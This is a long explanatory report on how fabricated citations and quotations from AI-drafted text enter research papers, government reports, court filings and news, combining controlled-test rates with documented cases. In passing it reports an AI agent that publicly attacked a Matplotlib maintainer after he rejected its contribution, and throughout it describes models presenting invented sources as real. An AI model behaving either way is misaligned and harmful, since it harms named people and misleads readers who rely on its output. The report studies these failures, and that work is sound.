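# How fabrications in AI-drafted public writing spread

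## From an AI draft to the public record

People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help write research papers, court filings, government reports and news stories. These models produce text by predicting likely next words, and some of that text cites articles or court cases that don't exist, or quotes remarks nobody made. If the person who publishes the text misses the error, the invented item enters the public record under a human name. Other writers can then copy it, search engines can list it, and AI systems can reuse it.

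Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe a small example from dentistry. Early in 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted online in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a work, did not lead to the preprint.

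An item like this can pass through five steps, and something has to go wrong at each one. A model drafts it, a person publishes it, other people cite it or an index lists it, an AI system retrieves it while answering a question, and a later model may train on it.

### The five steps

Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental article, told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had used ChatGPT to help find relevant references, and that this one was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". The drafting step fails only if a model composes a reference from patterns it has learned instead of copying one from a database. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) notes that text generators do not assess whether their output is true. Errors can appear even when the writer has not asked for new sources. The same work reports that in April 2025 Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, used Anthropic's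 model Claude only to format legal citations, and Claude introduced errors into them.

A fabrication gets published only if people miss it, usually at several stages. Duane says that the authors checked ChatGPT's suggestions independently and that the corrupted one slipped in during drafting. Reviewers and editors see the paper next, but the librarian Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that reviewers focus on method and argument, and copy editors on consistent formatting. Some journals run automated checks, which typically test the format and whether a DOI works, so a reference with no DOI passes.

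Fabricated citations also spread because they look right. Naddaf and Quill examine one that a model generated in an experiment, for a 2022 article on single-session mental health interventions by Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but Schleider has published on such interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider. The volume and page numbers are plausible for the year, and the DOI begins like the journal's real ones. Readers who know the field well may be the most inclined to believe the article exists.

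The third step depends on how scholarly indexes work. According to Tay, an index usually collects documents, extracts their reference lists, tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the links. When a reference matches nothing, Google Scholar may still create an entry, probably once several papers have cited the same thing. This citation-only entry contains only the details those papers gave, with no document behind it. The practice is useful because it counts citations to books that exist only in print. But an invented reference can get an entry in the same way, and it spreads further if another author cites the entry without trying to open the work.

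Cabanac's reference spread no further because the alert went to Cabanac himself, who was certain to recognize the error. He reported it in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and in March the journal corrected the article to cite his preprint.

In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, the education researcher Williamson (2026) describes another non-existent paper, which got further. A manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited "Education governance and datafication", supposedly published by Williamson in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He had never written it. A web search turned up the same title with a co-author, a different journal and the year 2022, and Google Scholar also had an entry for it.

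Tay used this paper to demonstrate the fourth step. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find it. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and linked to a page from another journal that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social media post from its supposed authors. A fabricated item passes this step only if a search can find a page that repeats it, the system treats the repetition as proof, and the user accepts the answer.

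Whether invented references complete the fifth step is disputed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which future models will learn these errors, because developers often train models on open-access papers that now contain invented references. For that to happen, a developer has to collect the page and keep it through filtering, and the model then has to learn one short string among billions well enough to reproduce it. Tay thinks a model is unlikely to learn the string that well, because such errors are too small a fraction of the training text to shape what it writes, but he says he has seen no study that tests this.

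### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a source, quotation, person, event or figure that a text presents as real but that does not exist, such as a quotation attributed to a judge who never said it. This report covers fabrications in AI-drafted text. Text is AI-drafted here if a language model wrote a substantial part of it and a person or organisation then published it under their own name.

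An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. İlter (2026) gives a clear example in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, a reference to a paper on the translation system IndicTrans that lists "The AI Guy" as its author. No trace of the paper was found.

Many fabrications are subtler. İlter calls a reference chimeric when each part is plausible, and some parts belong to real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. One of his examples is a survey paper's citation of Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. The citation gives the correct identifier, but its list of authors is invented and "with GPT-4" has been added to the title. Anyone who follows the identifier finds a real paper and may well stop checking.

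Researchers draw the line between a chimeric reference and a garbled real one in different places. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, classes a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year). İlter instead counts a reference as having faulty metadata if it points to an identifiable work but alters the title or an author's name. Cabanac's reference is a hallucination under the *CiteAudit* rule but could be classed either way under İlter's. If the test is whether the article described exists, the reference is chimeric, because *Nature* published no such paper.

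A misrepresented source is a different failure. Suppose the dental article had cited Cabanac's preprint with every detail correct, but as evidence for the carbon footprint of a filling. The preprint exists but has nothing to do with fillings. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim, and notes that a citation can fail on both counts. Looking up the title shows only whether the source exists. Somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim, which is why Zhao and colleagues regard misuse of real sources as the harder problem.

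The literature has no settled vocabulary for AI fabrications. "Hallucination" is the most common word for a model's false output, although critics object that a model cannot misperceive because it perceives nothing. Invented references are also called ghost, phantom and Frankenstein citations. "Zombie citation" is best avoided because Williamson uses it for citations to works that never existed, while Tay uses it in an older sense, for citations to real papers that their journals have retracted.

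None of these definitions mentions intent. Disinformation is falsehood that someone knowingly spreads to deceive, and by Duane's account nobody involved in the dental article meant to deceive anyone. The categories can overlap. A paper mill, a business that sells places on author lists, may publish a wholly fabricated paper knowing that its references are false. An author who suspects that a chatbot's references are unreliable but does not check them falls somewhere between the paper mill and an honest oversight. Naddaf and Quill report that scholars still disagree about when to call invented references misconduct.

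An invented reference does not prove that a machine was involved. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, which nearly 400 publications had cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Conference organisers put the example in their templates, and some authors forgot to delete it. "Education governance and datafication" may have human origins too. Tay found that some papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although their outlets are so poor that the dates are doubtful. Ordinary slips, such as a misspelt name or a wrong year, are older still and usually leave the work findable. Anyone measuring how many errors AI has added first has to subtract those made without it.

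### The slow way back and the fast way back

An item already in print can return to an AI system through training or through retrieval.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, called pretraining data. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the developer's software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes this as showing the model "a vast amount of human knowledge over months". The finished model consists of those numbers and does not keep the documents on file. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the public internet as one of three main sources of training material, along with data from partners and information from users, trainers and researchers. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), before training the company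 excludes sites known for spam or harmful material and takes steps to remove duplicates. Neither measure would identify one false reference in a respectable journal.

Fabrications return to AI models slowly because each new generation trains from scratch on a new dataset, as OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* explains. Neither an invented reference that appears today nor its correction can enter a model until the next round of training. If a developer copied the dental article before March 2026, the copy still contains the *Nature* version.

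In retrieval, the system looks up documents, usually on the web, while it answers. The model itself does not change, but the text of each page is added to the material it uses to compose its reply. A false reference can therefore appear in an answer as soon as search can find the page that contains it, without any new training. It can also disappear quickly once someone corrects the page, provided no other page repeats it.

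The companies use separate web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, for training and search. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, and its OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers. Another OpenAI agent, ChatGPT-User, may open a page when a user asks a question. Anthropic's *Model training notice* names ClaudeBot as the company's collector of training text, and Anthropic runs Claude-SearchBot for search. Website owners can allow one kind of crawler and block the other. If a site allows both of OpenAI's crawlers, the company may use a single crawl for training and search, so one visit can make a false reference available for both.

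Retrieval can also prevent fabricated references if it draws on a closed collection. Tay describes a design that some academic search tools could use. Every stored passage has an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier exists and replaces it with the full reference, so the model cannot make up an author or title. It can still misrepresent the passage. A chatbot that searches the open web has no such list to check against.

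### Two kinds of harm to later models

A later model might learn a particular falsehood, such as that Cabanac published an article in *Nature*, and repeat it when asked for Cabanac's publications. Or its quality might decline generally because too much of its training text came from earlier models. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy or variety model collapse, though they define the term in several ways.

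Either harm can occur without the other, so proving one doesn't prove the other. A model could repeat the *Nature* article and still beat its predecessor on every general test. Machine-written text with no fabrications could make a model duller if the text were monotonous enough. Even a single learned falsehood is hard to prove. A new model that produces "Education governance and datafication" may have learned the title in training, retrieved it from the web, or invented it again by combining the same obvious words with the same well-known author.

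### What each kind of evidence can answer

In controlled tests, researchers ask a model for references and check each one. These tests measure how often drafts contain fabrications under those conditions, but not how often fabrications reach print, because they leave out any author, reviewer or editor who might catch them first.

Case reports start with something that did reach the public. Cabanac's alert shows that a bad reference got through, and roughly how. Such reports can't give a rate, however many are collected, because they leave out the fabrications nobody noticed. To estimate a rate, researchers use audits, in which they check the reference lists of many published works against databases and count the references they can't find. These unmatched references may be invented, misprinted, or real but missing from the databases. A genuine reference wrongly flagged as invented is a false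 positive. When invented references are rare, false positives can outnumber them even if the test flags only a small share of genuine references.

Tracing studies follow single items after publication to find out who repeats them, whether corrections spread as far, and whether AI answers repeat them. Trials of remedies examine points where someone could have intervened. The remedies include software that detects AI-drafted text or faulty references, provenance labels (notices, attached records or hidden marks that show how a text was made), and rules that hold authors responsible for what they sign. The most important result of such a trial is whether fewer fabrications get published or believed, which a tool can fail to achieve even if it scores well on a test set.

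The most direct evidence of harm to later models comes from theory and from experiments in which researchers train models on known mixtures of human and machine text and compare the results. Because the researchers control the mixture, they can attribute differences in the results to it. They cannot do this with commercial models, since each differs from the one before in many ways at once. But an experimental mixture may look little like the text that companies use, so the experiments need to be checked against real training data and the models trained on it.

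## Controlled tests of how often models invent sources

In tests published since 2023, the share of references that a model made up has ranged from almost none to 91%. Newer models generally make up fewer, but the share also depends on the subject, the wording of the request, whether the model has access to the web, and how the researchers define an invented reference.

### Why a model writes a reference that doesn't exist

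A model predicts a reference just as it predicts any other text. If thousands of documents cite a paper, the most likely continuation of its title is the real one. If only one or two do, the model may have learned how titles in that field sound and which people publish in which journals, but not that particular paper, and it can still complete the reference.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Models from DeepSeek and Meta gave other titles and wrongly placed the degree at Harvard and MIT, respectively. None gave the right title or year, though all three titles were plausible for a specialist in machine learning theory.

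Their explanation begins with pretraining. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones, so they compare writing with the easier task of sorting. For a model fresh from pretraining they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. V is the number of plausible true statements, and E is the number of plausible false ones. The sorting error is the share of statements the same model misclassifies in a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small.

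A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. Its sorting error is then close to a half, and its error rate is close to one. V/E is even smaller for paper titles, which have far more than 364 plausible wrong versions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier derived a rule of thumb that the error rate for facts that follow no pattern should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when everything in the training text is true.

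None of this proves that a chatbot has to invent sources. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them making things up. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one in ten chance of guessing a title therefore earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so a developer who tunes it to score well will tune it to guess. This part of their argument rests on incentives rather than a mathematical proof. They want the makers of the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know".

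### Tests from 2023 to early 2026

The usual baseline is a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, to write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and searched by hand for all 636 works cited. According to Naser's summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. The invented references often had real authors and made-up titles.

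Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave models the more specialised task of finding studies that met the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews on injuries of the shoulder's rotator cuff. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, which is a more lenient rule than *CiteAudit*'s. Even so, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, as were 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of those from Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini. Many of GPT-4's real references weren't useful either, since only 16 of its 119 references were among the studies that the human reviewers had chosen.

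By November 2025, researchers had turned to asking which topics lead models to invent sources. That month, Linardon and colleagues published a test of GPT-4o on mental health topics. According to Naser, they found that 6% of the references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Mallett (2025) covered the research for the technology site Tech.co under the headline "Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". Fabrication rates of 6 to 29% cannot average more than half, so the headline figure probably includes real references with errors.

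Naser's own test, from March 2026, has a similar problem of definition. It asked ten models, several of them small or cheap, such as GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software searched three scholarly databases for each of the 69,557 references and scored the best match out of 100, mainly on how similar the titles were. Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

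Those rates count unmatched references, most of which were probably real. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79, and a model with web search classified 71 of a sample of 75 from that band as genuine. Lowering the threshold to 65 lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the unmatched references, or about 2.5% of everything tested, had no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. The rest, which fell between these and the near matches, were distorted versions of real titles, many of which would count as chimeric.

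The comparisons within Naser's data are more informative than the headline rates. GPT-5-mini did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, at both thresholds, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so newer models are not always better. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent works than for seminal ones. At the stricter threshold, references in structural engineering failed about twice as often as those in AI. The differences by recency and field both fit the idea that models invent sources where they have little training text.

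Naser ran each prompt three times. The databases contained 28.6% of the titles that a model gave in only one run and 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. A model tends to repeat the title of a real paper but make up a different false one each time, though a made-up title as obvious as "Education governance and datafication" could well come up twice.

Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies. The software that checked those replies used stricter rules for recognising a citation, so it may have missed a few. Still, the result suggests that writers get invented references mostly when they ask for references, or for a kind of document that needs them.

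In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 was a statistically significant step back, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations.

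That rate is lower than the others, but it applies to each citation. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one error. Liu and colleagues add that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so checking them takes more work even if the rate stays the same.

### What web search fixes

A model that looks sources up can copy the title and authors from a page instead of composing them, which should remove most invented references. Search does less to make the cited claim accurate, because the model still has to find the right passage and report it correctly, and sometimes it has only an abstract or a few lines from a search result. Kalai and colleagues apply their analysis to models with search as well, and conclude that the usual scoring still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

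In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately. They assembled 950 opening questions in law, medicine, research and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and every message told the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims. Programming had separate rules because code rarely comes with citations. The research questions came from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers were obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half were famous, with more than 1,000. To keep the cost down, they used 100 opening questions per subject and checked five claims from each reply, up to 1,500 claims per model and subject.

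Software built on GPT-5-mini searched for each cited work, read the full text where it could, and judged whether the work exists with the details given and whether it supports the claim. In one example, the reference is to a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and every detail is correct. But the claim is that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, while the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

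To check the software, two postgraduates marked more than 120 claims by hand. The software agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The software's figures for references are therefore fairly reliable, and those for content are less so.

On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and the share of claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Fan and colleagues also report the share of claims that failed either check, and subtracting the reference failures from it leaves the claims that misrepresented their sources.

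| Model, on research questions | Reference missing or wrong | Reference correct, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search halved misrepresentation for Opus 4.5 but barely changed it for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2's reference failures fell by more than three quarters. Fan and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources explains the difference. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. If so, GPT-5.2 was often citing a better kind of source without having read it. In law, the share of GPT-5.2's claims that failed either check rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search.

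Fan and colleagues deliberately wrote hard questions, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They note that on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, hallucination rates fell to about 1% for GPT-5 family models without web access. Most of the difference between 1% and 84% comes from the questions asked.

Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks, papers and facts and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to guess about the obscure items and to decline to answer about the invented ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while a fictitious one leaves none. This matches the pattern in Linardon's test and is a problem for specialists, who often ask about obscure papers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's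 first reply also reappeared later in the same conversation.

### The newest models

Every model in these tests now has a successor, which is normal for the field. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) surveyed 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the models' median age was 474 days when the results appeared. Of the publications from 2026, 68.7% evaluated models at least a year old.

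Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, addressed the lag by repeating the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. The two Stanford researchers used the original set-ups on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. These included large and small models, some of which anyone can download. One of the 50 findings was Walters and Wilder's. Given the 2023 prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best current models' rate of fabricated citations is at or close to zero.

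This is the best evidence that the problem Walters and Wilder found has largely disappeared from leading models. Queen and Zou class it as "expired", along with 21 of their other findings. A finding expires when a trend line fitted across the panel falls to a fifth of the original effect or less, so the fabrication rate on that line could still be as high as 11%, a fifth of the original 55%. Individual models can be well above the line, and Queen and Zou report that some still fabricate citations. They class two related problems, hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages, as weakened but still present.

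The retest also covers only one kind of task, writing short literature reviews. It checks whether the cited works exist, so a misrepresented source would pass. It doesn't overturn the legal result either. Liu and colleagues used the free version of GPT-5.1, which is older than the two models that did well, and court opinions are a different literature from journal articles.

The improvement doesn't contradict the theory, because Kalai and colleagues' lower bound applies to a model straight out of pretraining, not to a finished product. Developers can get below the bound by teaching the model to decline or by giving it a search tool, and a fall in the rate doesn't by itself show which of these caused it.

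### From a test rate to a published rate

Controlled tests measure how often models invent references. The share of published references that are invented also depends on how many references models supply and how many inventions authors and editors catch. Suppose, for illustration, that models supplied one in twenty of the references in newly published papers, that they invented a tenth of those, and that authors and editors caught half of the inventions. Then one published reference in 400 would be invented. If authors and editors caught nine in ten, it would be one in 2,000. A change in either of the factors that the tests don't measure can outweigh an improvement in the model. Small rates also add up across a large literature. Zhao and colleagues conservatively estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references.

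The second factor depends on which models people use. GPT-6.1-Sol's near-zero rate doesn't help a litigant without a lawyer who drafts a filing with an older free model. Publication also takes time, so a paper that appears now may contain references that a chatbot supplied a year or more ago. The benefits of better models should therefore appear in print late and unevenly.

Looking up every title will catch most invented references but no misrepresented sources, so it changes the mix of errors as well as the number. With search switched on, Opus 4.5 misrepresented about three sources for every reference it got wrong when answering Fan and colleagues' research questions, and GPT-5.2 misrepresented about seven. If authors check only that the sources exist, misrepresentation will make up an even larger share of the errors left in print. An audit that matches reference lists against databases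 would show an improvement because it wouldn't detect the misrepresented sources.

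## Case reports from government, consulting, courts and journalism

When a fabrication reaches the public, a court judgment or a correction often shows who drafted the text, who approved it and who eventually checked the facts.

### Government reports and the consultants who write them

In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which the US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chairs, published an assessment of why so many American children are in poor health. The commission included several cabinet secretaries, and its report had more than 500 footnotes. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited works did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University. NOTUS also found that the commission had misrepresented some real studies. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced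 the file the same day.

Fabrications in a report by the consulting firm Deloitte went uncorrected for longer. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system the department uses to penalise welfare recipients. After the department published it in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge. In early October the department replaced it with a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The department had already accepted the report by then, and it maintained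 that the corrections did not change the substance.

Fabrications have also appeared in documents about AI. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reported in June that a KPMG report on AI was full of hallucinations. The story also included a warning from GPTZero that citation hallucinations are rising. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. South Africa's government used AI to write its draft national policy on AI, according to the technology news site Techdirt, and withdrew the draft in April 2026 after fake citations came to light. The policy had not taken effect.

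A 2026 case about teenage pregnancy is better documented because it went to court. In June the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The new notices required every funded organisation to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. HHS supported this requirement with seven footnotes. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes how Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations that sued in July, checked all seven. Two of the cited papers did not exist. Three more references were chimeric, naming real authors who had published similarly titled articles in other journals.

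Talmor's side then found the real articles that HHS might have meant, and these did not support its claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS's claim was about the decisions of adolescents. Correcting the journal's name would therefore have replaced an invented reference with a real article that did not support the claim. Judge Christopher Cooper noted the problem in his opinion of 19 August, about two months after HHS issued the notices. Until then, grant applicants had to take the new requirement into account.

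Congress reserved three quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation had already proved effective. HHS conceded a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Crosscheck argues that the false references appeared where the law demanded evidence and none existed. The controlled tests are consistent with this, since models invent more when less has been written about a subject, and a model asked for studies of an untested idea can supply them only by making them up.

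*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, summarises a 2025 ruling from Mississippi involving a woman who represented herself. She had cited several cases on the central point of her argument. They fitted it so much better than her other citations that the judge became suspicious, and they turned out not to exist.

### Courts

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The case was a prominent warning to lawyers, but three years later an invented precedent passed through two levels of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales.

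The case concerned a boy, now 14, whom the CPS had decided to charge over something he allegedly did at 11. In February 2026 his solicitors asked for a review. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), which draws on the High Court's judgment, reports that Ravinder Dhillon, a Senior Crown Prosecutor, decided on 21 April to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The CPS did not send the written record to the boy's lawyers until 7 October, and they found the false citation before the High Court gave judgment on 29 October.

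The reference stood for more than five months, mostly because nobody outside the CPS could read it. It mattered because a prosecutor relied on it in deciding to keep a child in the criminal courts. Dhillon said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес that summarises a *Guardian* report. The two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but concluded that the error had not affected the outcome.

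The *Guardian* understands that *R v J* came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that it does not use AI to make legal decisions and that a person must check any AI output. If the *Guardian* is right, the checking rule failed because it depends on staff recognising that they are using AI, and someone who types a question into a search engine may not realise that they are. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) points out that this was the second such case for the CPS. Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reports that the CPS had already apologised for AI-generated citations in an extradition appeal.

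The boy's lawyers had every reason to read the document closely, but when nobody does, a court can base its own decision on an invented authority. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Two weeks later the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in the case of Hannah Payne. Charlotin attributes the false citations in that case to both the prosecutor and the judge.

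### News stories and books

In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib. He had rejected a contribution from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent had then posted an attack on him. The story included quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. The reporter, Benj Edwards, had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, so the software only had to copy from a real source. Shambaugh pointed out the error, and Ars Technica withdrew the story. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that Edwards, who covered AI, lost his job.

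Axios also reports that the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Publishers generally leave fact-checking to the author, so a quotation in a book may get less outside scrutiny than one in a newspaper.

An invented person cannot object to a false quotation the way Shambaugh did. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wrote that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. One of them, "Javier Morales", appeared in a story about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan. The EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published a story quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director.

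News-USA Today's failure differs from Deloitte's because nobody at the site seems to have been reviewing anything. Richman doesn't claim to know how the site produced its articles, and says the EFF objects to invented quotations "whether or not they're using AI". As in the other cases, the site used another organization's name. Readers who had never heard of News-USA Today might still trust the EFF.

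### Why nobody checked

In many of these cases, one person found the sources and another signed the text. Charlotin describes two American examples from May 2025. In *Garner v. Kadince*, in Utah, an unlicensed law clerk took a case from ChatGPT, and neither of the lawyers responsible read the petition before filing it. In *Versant Funding v. Teras*, in Florida, one lawyer drafted a document with AI and did not verify the citation, and a second lawyer signed it without checking.

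Clients and superiors also have little reason to open the footnotes if the conclusions look right. A department that pays a large firm for a review expects the firm to have read its own sources, and a chief prosecutor who confirms a decision mainly considers whether it is sensible. The Australian department insisted that the substance of Deloitte's review had not changed, which suggests that it had never given those references much weight.

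Readers have even less reason to check, because they rely on the name on the cover. Often the cited source has a trusted name too. The commission's report on children's health cited a paper apparently by a Columbia epidemiologist, and each name made the other more believable. This explanation is plausible, but these cases can't confirm it, since nobody knows how many readers would have looked up the same references in an anonymous document. Indifference may matter as much as trust. A March 2026 study cited by Axios found that service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content did so mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

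The people who noticed the fabrications either knew the subject personally or wanted to find a mistake. Rudge knew Crawford's work, and Shambaugh knew what he had written. The boy's lawyers and Talmor were looking for weaknesses in an opponent's case, and the journalists at NOTUS were looking for a story. No routine internal check found the fabrication in any of these cases. These cases don't show how well internal checks work, though, because when an editor deletes an invented quotation before publication, there is no incident to report.

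### Proving that AI was the cause

The best evidence that AI invented a reference is an admission, such as Deloitte's disclosure in its corrected report or the CPS's apology in the extradition appeal. Sometimes the software leaves a trace. In the children's health report, *Washington Post* reporters found web links containing a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. In Brazil, a lawyer filed a petition with "Criado com MobiOffice" (created with MobiOffice) on its pages, and the Supreme Federal Court established that MobiOffice includes an AI writing assistant. The label alone shows only which program the lawyer used, but the court concluded that AI had written the text because the petition also contained fictitious citations.

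Often the only evidence that a writer used AI is the error itself. An Israeli judge whose case Charlotin lists could not see how a reference to a wholly fictional judgment could arise except through AI. Judge Cooper inferred AI use less directly, calling studies that do not exist, or do not support the claim, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Nonexistent studies are the stronger evidence, because people were citing real papers for things they don't say long before chatbots existed. It is much harder to invent a complete paper by accident, and two in a list of seven are difficult to explain as slips. But a writer can copy an invented reference from someone else, as hundreds did with Elsevier's formatting example.

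In *State v. Smith*, a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that did not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that she admitted this, admitted too little checking, and could not explain how the citations got there. But she stated that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations had come from, and did not need to, because a lawyer has to verify citations however she found them.

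She denied that AI wrote the section, but the cases could still have come from AI. She may have found them in an AI answer to a web search, as the English prosecutor apparently did, or copied them from someone else's document. In another English case, a former solicitor, Bandla, denied using AI and said he had relied on Google searches. The solicitors' regulator could not find at least 27 of the cases he had cited. Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its results, so his account may have been accurate even if the cases came from a model. Charlotin records the tool as "Google Search (Allegedly)".

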